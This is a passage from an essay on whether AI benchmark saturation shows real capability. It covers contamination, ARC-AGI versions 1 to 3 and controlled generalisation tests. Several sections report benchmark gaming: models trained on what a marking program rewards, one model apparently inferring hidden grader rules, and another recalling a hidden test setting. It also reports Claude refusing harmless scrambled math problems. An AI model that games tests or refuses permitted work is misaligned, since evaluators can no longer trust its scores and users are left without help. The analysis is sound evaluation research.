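Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler standard. They collected 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported results, and counted a benchmark as passed if any of the companies' models had reached 80%. Models had passed 27. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, 8 from 2024 and 2 from earlier, both of them tests of video understanding. Deveci and Ataman concluded that models had passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but by their own counts 10 benchmarks that old had not been passed, so models had passed at most 27 of 37. "Nearly all" does fit the benchmarks released before 2024.

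An 80% threshold also measures something different from saturation. LiveBench's leading models were practically tied, but the test would count as unsolved because they scored below 80%. A test on which the leaders scored 81% and 95% would count as passed, even though it still separated them easily.

### How a score reaches the ceiling

The simplest explanation for a very high score is that the model can do the task. If so, it should do about as well on new questions and on other tests of the same ability. The research institute Epoch AI used problems from 2025 mathematics contests, which models were unlikely to have seen in training, and sorted them by difficulty on a ten-point scale. Several models solved more than 95% of the problems at levels 2 to 5. GPT-5 solved 69% at level 6, and no model at the time solved either of the two problems at level 9. The high scores at the lower levels seem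 to reflect real ability, but they were little guide to performance on the hardest problems.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. The clearest sign of it is a model that recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this in four openly available base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and reproduced a typo. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

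The researchers then marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The corrected scores could be too low, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised, or too high, because the correction only catches word-for-word copies.

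Reworded copies are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and of 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies. They then trained models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. This was roughly the rate of copies they had estimated for real training data. The models' accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions they had not seen in any form.

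New questions of the same type will not always expose the problem, so we also need a different test of the same ability. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 more heavily on MuSR, its score rose by about 20 points there but did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles. The puzzles were a weak check because the model scored close to chance on them from the start. But across the whole study, most gains did not carry over to related tests.

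Developers can get a similar effect without any copies by training a model on thousands of problems in the test's format, or on whatever its marking program rewards. A large drop in score after a small change to the task is a sign of this. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, two recent models lost 13 and 16 points after such changes to familiar programming tasks. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also seemed to have picked up some of the hidden marking rules. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. When researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden marking program checks. It mentioned apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may have been good guesses.

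A test can also contain shortcuts. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question tends to be the longest or the most carefully worded, a model can learn to choose it without solving the problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite work in which models learned to pick the right option without reading the question. To check for this, we can hide the questions and show only the options. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 60% would mean the model can work out many of the answers from the options alone.

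Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, creating a false ceiling. If the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a perfect model scores 95%, which looks like a limit of AI. Experts can check for this by reviewing the answers that the test marked wrong. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. For example, the tests for one problem accepted only solutions that used a particular function name, which the problem's description never mentioned.

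If nobody could pass those 82 problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. A ceiling like this can also help reveal contamination, because a model that scores above it must have information that isn't in the questions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

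### Which tests people build

Even if every high score reflected real ability, the tests that AI has beaten would still cover a biased sample of what people can do, because they favor work that is cheap to mark. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer or run a software test for almost nothing. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports that expert marking is the best way to judge most other work but is slow and expensive, so developers mainly use it to check cheaper methods. Studies of saturation can narrow the sample further. Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks that used images, had unclear scoring, or had too few published results. None of their 60 benchmarks follows a system through months of work, which a good test of continual learning would have to do.

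A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose 30% of the tasks people do are checkable, meaning the results are easy to mark, but 45 of 50 benchmarks cover such tasks. Suppose also that an AI system can do 90% of checkable tasks and 30% of the others. If the benchmarks are otherwise typical, it will beat about 42 of the 50, or 84%, although it can do only 48% of the tasks people do.

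Benchmarks are also biased against AI in one way. Ofir Press, a creator of the original SWE-bench, thinks a new benchmark is already dead if the best model scores 80% on it at launch, and El Filali and Bedar recommend that leading models start between 0.1% and 10%. If designers choose questions because current models fail them, the benchmark will be harder than typical tasks of the same kind, so a high score on it is a bigger achievement than the same score on a random sample of those tasks. But this offsets the bias in AI's favour only within the kinds of task that people build benchmarks for.

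### Many tests at once

Optimists can reply that a flaw might explain one saturated benchmark but is unlikely to explain dozens, on subjects as different as law, programming and reading. If ten tests each had a 30% chance of being beatable through some flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all ten were beatable would be about 6 in a million.

But the flaws are probably not independent. Training data that includes one public test is likely to include others, and ERNIE recited questions from tests of programming, science, mathematics and general knowledge. Even a 5% chance of one flaw affecting all ten tests would matter far more than the 6 in a million. DeepSeek's result supports the optimists better, because the model kept nearly all of its average score over 20 benchmarks when the researchers gave it no credit for recited questions.

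Another way to test the reply is to measure how closely scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

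Other studies measure how much of the variation in scores a single number per model can capture. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 12 benchmarks and 96 model versions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 10 benchmarks and 156 models. For people taking cognitive tests, the figure is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The pattern extends to tests that resemble paid work. In Zhu's data, a model's average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on four such tests, though the average used for each test included the other three.

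These correlations support the optimists' case less than they seem to. If benchmarks on different subjects largely measure the same thing, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes, forty saturated benchmarks provide far fewer than forty separate pieces of evidence.

General improvement over time also inflates the correlations. Suppose a company improves its models' law scores from 20% to 50% to 80% over three years and, through separate work, improves their chemistry scores from 30% to 55% to 90%. Both tests rank the three models in the same order, so their rank correlation is perfect even though the two abilities are unrelated. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the general trend over time and checking whether models that are good for their date on one test are also good for their date on others. When Krakauer did this with 19 models and five benchmarks, the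 share of variation that a single number captured fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu looked only at the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and the main factor's share of it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. In both analyses, a strong general factor remains after the adjustment.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. A single number captured 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group had only four models, far too few to show that the factor weakened, and one factor still dominates in Zhu's larger sample from July 2026.

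We most need to know why the factor exists, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but saturation on many tests would be good evidence about untested abilities only in the deep world.

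The "Claudiness" in the title is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the largest pattern in Epoch AI's data was strength at tasks that require a model to act on a computer, combined with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The pattern was only borderline significant. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world, though the spending would make sense even if that training carried over to other tasks.

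A better test would use an uncontaminated benchmark for something unusual and check whether scores on it rise with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on, so they can't tell what would be unusual. The ten-ability comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 is a rough substitute because it includes long-term memory storage, which ordinary benchmarks rarely test. The score for that ability did not improve, while the total more than doubled.

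## A test rebuilt each time it is beaten: ARC-AGI, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that its results would be informative even when outsiders don't know what a company trained its models on. He made every question different from the others and kept the important ones secret. AI systems have now beaten three versions of the test, and ARC Prize is preparing a fourth. The series in effect repeatedly tests whether success with one kind of unfamiliar problem carries over to the next.

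### Chollet's theory and the first puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. His formal definition is long, but without its weighting terms it comes down to an average, over many tasks, of this ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

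Generalisation difficulty is the part of a solution that a system could not have taken from what it had already seen. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 8 units. Both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 2 units of experience and the other needs 14. Dividing difficulty by the sum of knowledge and experience gives 8/4, or 2, for the fast learner and 8/16, or 0.5, for the slow one. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program for a job, and no general method can find that program.

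ARC-AGI is a practical substitute that keeps the bottom of the ratio small. Its puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with goals, and each puzzle comes with only about three to five examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids in which a hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape, or to let the shapes fall as if under gravity. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

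People take about 30 seconds on average to solve such a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%. They may have been better than most, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of a public set.

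For five years AI did much worse. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced all the examples. Language models grew much larger over the same period but made little progress on the puzzles. In 2024 the best competition entries passed 50% with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on variations of the examples in the puzzle it is about to attempt.

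In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. This jump is the best evidence that the test was tracking a real obstacle. Years of larger pretraining runs had barely raised scores, but a new training method raised them sharply and then proved useful for programming and much else.

A model can also do well on ARC without broad training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. Researchers trained it from scratch on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of a public set of puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. o3 was tested on different puzzles, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the small model can only transform coloured grids,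 so a score in the seventies can't by itself be a sign of general intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-2

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules longer. A solver might have to carry out several steps, each depending on the result of the last, or apply a rule differently depending on context. The average puzzle takes a person about five minutes. Longer rules are especially hard for programs that search blindly, because with 100 basic operations to choose from, there are 10,000 possible two-step rules but 10 billion five-step rules.

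Cognizant's small model scored about 17% on the new puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%, compared with about 53% on the original puzzles, so very little of its gain carried over to longer rules. The often-quoted fall from 87.5% to 3% mixes two different systems, because the 87.5% came from a more expensive model.

Vahdati and colleagues compared 82 approaches and found that scores dropped by a factor of two to three from one version of the test to the next for every family of methods. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in how AI combines simple rules into complex ones. That conclusion did not hold up for the leading models. Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%. The start-up Poetiq reached 54% by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep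 Think had scored 84.6%, compared with 60% for the average person who took the test.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on the first version and 92.5% on the second, according to ARC Prize's results table. The gap between the two versions was down to five points, though it had once seemed fundamental.

ARC Prize also runs a competition in which entries must work offline with limited computing power, where the same thing happened a year later. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

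Models may have become better at reasoning in general, or companies may have trained them on huge numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes the second happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its technical report explains how this could happen. A company asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, uses a program to check the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeats the process until it has covered millions of puzzles. The secret test puzzles are then not very different from those the model has practised.

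The report's direct evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions mentioned neither the test's name nor which colour each number stands for. Gemini's written reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, though not necessarily the secret puzzles, and knowing the colours isn't enough to solve any of them. Still, this exposure makes a high score weaker evidence that a model can handle other kinds of novelty.

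### Games without instructions

ARC Prize responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games. Of these, 110 are secret and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. In one public game, cd82, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

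The designers wanted to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out a goal, and planning how to reach it. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they looked at whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

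ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play each game once, and kept a game only if at least two people finished it. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, were successful. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one called bp35, and the secret games are harder than the public ones.

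### How the scoring makes progress look sudden

For each level that an AI system completes, its score is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)².

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, at launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who completed the level and raised the cap for each level to 115%, so that one bad level wouldn't spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. The overall score still can't exceed 100%. The changes added about half a percentage point to typical scores.

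If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the formula gives (10/100)², or 1%. Suppose that every three months a company halves the number of moves its models need, from 80 to 40 to 20 to 10. Their scores would be 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%. Each improvement is proportionally the same, but three-quarters of the increase in the score comes in the last three months.

Two other rules have a similar effect. To save money, ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the number of moves a person needs. A system that would need 100 moves where a person needs 10 scores 0, and the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A system that plays the first two levels as efficiently as a person, then gets stuck, earns 20% for the game.

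A forum user called momom2 complained that these rules guarantee people a high score, punish anything below human performance, and come close to a pass-or-fail measure. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but there is a good reason for the square. ARC Prize wanted to give little credit to systems that try everything, since they will often stumble on the answer eventually. In a trial competition in 2025, the two best entries relied on searching through as many moves as possible, and the winner scored 12.58%.

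### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The models could still have completed quite a few early levels, because finishing the first level of a five-level game at the slowest pace allowed adds only about 0.3% to the score for that game.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at why the next two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, still scored below half a percent. AI coding tools compared 160 recorded games, including the models' reasoning, with correct strategies that staff had written, and a person then checked the findings. The most common problem was that models identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by the sixth move that one key rotated the container and another dipped it in paint, but it didn't combine these facts into a plan.

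Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout, when the aim was to combine keys. Models could also complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level happened to forgive the mistake, but the next one required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

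The scores then rose quickly. The second column below is for harnesses that carry over a model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
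| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize, but OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. Faisal reports the standard-harness results for the last three models from ARC Prize's December analysis. ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the harness Fable 5.2 used to score 97.7%, but it can't have been the standard one.

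In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's score of 7.8% both scandalously good and scandalously bad. It was about 18 times the score of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, but still low for a model that OpenAI said had carried out part of another model's training by itself. Alberto expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they did so eight weeks later.

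The most widely shared comparison made this progress look even faster than it was. It set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two had used different harnesses (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

We can also undo the squaring to compare the number of moves. If a system completed every level and always needed the same multiple of the human number of moves, a score of 7.8% would mean 3.6 times as many moves as a person. Opus 5's 30.2% would mean 1.8 times as many, Astra's 62.7% would mean 1.3 times and Fable 5.2's 81.2% would mean 1.1 times. These are only rough equivalents, because real systems leave some levels unfinished. They suggest very rapid progress since July, but a far less abrupt change than the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% suggests.

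The best model also played differently. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do this in the spring. Because the obstacle had been clearly described before a model overcame it, this is stronger evidence than a high score alone.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only in moves, and a model can think for any length of time between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. Human players received around $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. Astra had caught up with people in moves but still cost many times more per game.

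### Is the harness part of the system?

The standard harness gives every model the same short instructions and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's settings also preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and compress the game record when it no longer fits in the context window.

The argument began in July. The official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reran the model with its own settings and got 38.3%, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He would accept general settings that any customer can use, provided they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that companies' models would then be tested under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if the companies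 reported the settings and the cost.

Supporters of the standard harness can point out that those conditions changed which model led in November. GPT-6.2 Astra led when it could keep its reasoning, but Fable 5.2 led by 11 points under the standard rules. Without a common harness, it is hard to know whether a company has improved its model or the software around it. The technical report also argues on principle that an AGI shouldn't need tools or special preparation, because people at the testing centre learn the games without them.

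But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A player who forgot their reasoning after each move and had only a few notes to go on would probably do much worse. The standard harness isn't a neutral choice either. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify how to present a game to a model, so someone has to decide whether the harness supplies images, grids of symbols, descriptions of objects or a list of what changed after the last move.

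Constantin's best evidence that the harness explains Astra's high score is that Astra got 96.7% with OpenAI's settings even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that remembering earlier work matters more in these games than thinking hard about each move. But Sol also had OpenAI's memory settings in July and scored only 38.3%, so a much better score required a stronger model as well as the memory.

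The higher score seems the right one for judging whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as well as a person, since OpenAI's settings pass Chollet's test. The standard score is useful for measuring how much a model loses when it has to rely on its own notes. Patel's complaint about continual learning was that written notes leave out too much of what a worker has learned. In these games, the loss was about 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16 for Fable 5.2. Some models are evidently much better at taking notes than others, so this weakness may be shrinking.

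A harness made specially for the test can greatly raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run code to search through its earlier moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

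The Duke harness helped greatly with TR87 and not at all with BP35, though neither was among the three games that the researchers had been working with. ARC Prize concluded that the success of such harnesses on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder described the 97.1% as a result on a known game. But BP35 is also hard for people, and only 2 of 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The result fits a useful but limited general tool at least as well as it fits a trick that works only on familiar games.

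Later results favour that reading. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, won first place for best paper in the 2026 competition with her co-authors, using a similar idea. The company Tufa Labs won the main ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, also on games its developers had never seen. Specially prepared systems can therefore do well across a large range of new games of this type. The competition doesn't test whether they could do anything outside such games.

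### Does success carry over?

ARC Prize's results table allows a fairly direct check, because it lists many models' scores on all three versions. Here are five from the second half of 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
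| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on the puzzles, but Sonnet scores nearly 30 times as much as Inkling on the games. The harness, which the table doesn't label, could explain part of this gap. But even if Inkling's score rose by the same factor as Sol's did with OpenAI's settings, it would reach only about 13%. The squared scoring also exaggerates the gap, but the two models would still be far apart without it. So models with similarly high scores on the puzzles can perform very differently on the games.

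A high score on the games predicts a high score on the puzzles much better than the reverse. Every model in ARC Prize's table with more than 30% on the games has at least 83% on the harder puzzles. We would expect this if the games require the reasoning that the puzzles test, plus something more. Astra's success suggests that AI can now do the additional part too, at least in games with fixed rules.

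Models are also beating the tests sooner. The first lasted five years before o3's result. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 11 months until a model scored 84.6%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months. An optimist can take this as a sign that models are gaining a general ability to learn, which makes each new test easier for them. Alternatively, companies may now focus more on ARC-AGI and prepare for it more quickly, or AI progress as a whole may have sped up. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

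### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving goalposts

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, whereas earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones.

People understandably suspect ARC Prize of moving the goal. When it published human results for ARC-AGI-3, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Models closed the gap with humans within months, and ARC Prize still did not think AGI had arrived.

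If general AI must be able to learn such games, a system that fails at them isn't general, but success shows only that the system meets that one requirement. ARC Prize's underlying definition hasn't changed since 2019, but the technical report describes the remaining gap between AI and people as a moving target that calls for new versions of the test.

A series of necessary conditions could go on forever. Chollet proposed an end point when he announced o3's result in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, a new version of ARC-AGI is an attempt to find such tasks, and if ARC Prize finds them, AGI has not yet arrived.

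Under Chollet's rule, it matters what kind of invention a test targets. Ordinary people solved every task in the first three versions. Many people also come up with new ideas in daily life, such as a way to fix a broken chair with whatever is in the garage, and a test of this could satisfy the rule. A test of invention that only a few scientists manage would not, because current models could fail it and still be able to learn anything an ordinary person can. If ARC Prize again keeps only the tasks that at least two untrained people out of about ten can solve, it will be hard to argue that it has moved the goal.

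A low score when the next version launches will mean little by itself, because designers who keep drafting tasks until they find some that models fail will get low scores whether the remaining gap is wide or narrow. How hard those tasks were to find would be more informative. ARC Prize drafted and tested 414 candidate games to get the 135 in ARC-AGI-3, and it rejected games mainly because people couldn't solve them. For the next version, it could also publish how many drafts it rejected because existing models had already solved them. One draft in ten would mean that AI still has a weakness that is easy to find, while 99 in 100 would mean that people are still ahead on only a few kinds of task.

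## Controlled tests of generalisation

A system generalises when it succeeds at tasks that differ from those in its training. ARC Prize tests this by inventing puzzles that it hopes are new to every model. Other researchers take a problem that a model can already solve, change one thing about it and compare the results.

### How far is a test from the training data?

Nobody outside an AI company can say how unfamiliar a test is to the company's models. Companies keep their training data secret, and the data is so large that even someone with full access would struggle to find everything resembling a given question. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) adds that nobody has a principled way to decide what counts as unfamiliar to a model that has absorbed a large share of human knowledge.

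How hard a task looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found in *The Illusion of Thinking* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved one kind of puzzle when it took 31 moves, but failed at another that took only 11. They suspected that the web contains few examples of the second puzzle.

A controlled test avoids part of the problem. If a model answers 90% of some questions correctly but only 60% of the altered versions, the alteration affects its accuracy, even if we don't know how close either set is to the training data. We can also roughly order the alterations. The examples below are for a model trained only on arithmetic word problems about cooking.

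| Distance from the training | Example |
|---|---|
| Same problem, reworded | The cook prepares clams instead of shrimp |
| Same skill, greater difficulty | The recipe has twenty steps instead of two |
| New skill in the same field | Prove a general fact about whole numbers |
| New field with checkable answers | Fix a bug in a program that has tests |
| New field without checkable answers | Decide whether the restaurant should open a second branch |

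The order isn't strict, since a very long recipe could be harder for the model than a simple bug. General AI has to handle all five distances. Most controlled experiments cover only the first two, because a program can easily produce and mark thousands of questions for them.

### Altered questions

The best-known test of rewording is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. One template is about how long it takes to peel and sauté seafood. Suppose the cook peels 8 clams a minute, sautés 40 at a time in 12 minutes, and has 160 to prepare. Peeling takes 20 minutes and the four batches take 48, so the answer is 68 minutes. Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method. The researchers tested 25 models on 50 versions of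 each question, or 5,000 questions in total.

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer cut scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and his co-authors suggested that language models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

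The evidence from changed names and numbers now looks weaker. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that does not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change, and half of these cases were accounted for by the larger numbers in the new versions. With only 100 original questions, a small effect could be real without reaching significance. The paper also did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops.

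A 2026 successor, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues), uses much harder problems and keeps the numbers unchanged. It applies 13 alterations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. One alteration inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others spell every word backwards or wind the text through a grid, with instructions for decoding it. Here are the average drops for five of the eight models.

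| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came mostly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack. They think the open models' reasoning is too closely fitted to ordinary text. But much of the difficulty may come from decoding the text, because scrambling breaks up the familiar tokens that models read. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked through the grid row by row and 65% when it snaked column by column, although the mathematics was the same.

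By spring 2026, the best models kept nearly all their accuracy under changes much stranger than renaming a character. For these models, rewording no longer looks like an important obstacle on average.

An average can still hide bad cases. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched for the versions of a question most likely to make a model fail. Its program changes one blank at a time and keeps the versions on which the model's working differs most from the working it produced when it was right. Accuracy fell up to five times as much on these versions as on random ones. The models were fairly old, but *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives an example from a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose accuracy on a single olympiad problem fell from 70% to 20% when an expert reworded it. This example was chosen as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how common such drops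 are.

A deliberate search for failures can make even a reliable model look bad. If a model fails on 2 of every 100 versions of a problem, 50 random versions will contain about one failure, but a perfect search will return only failures. Those failures matter a great deal if someone is trying to make the model fail. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks a general method, although a person who understood the method would not usually fail because of an irrelevant change, such as making the problem about clams.

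Models have more trouble when altering a problem changes what a good response would be. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of 100 school problems and gave them to four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, misspellings and odd formatting. But all four did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing this out. They also did poorly when an added instruction contradicted the task, though a model that follows such an instruction may be following instructions too readily rather than reasoning badly.

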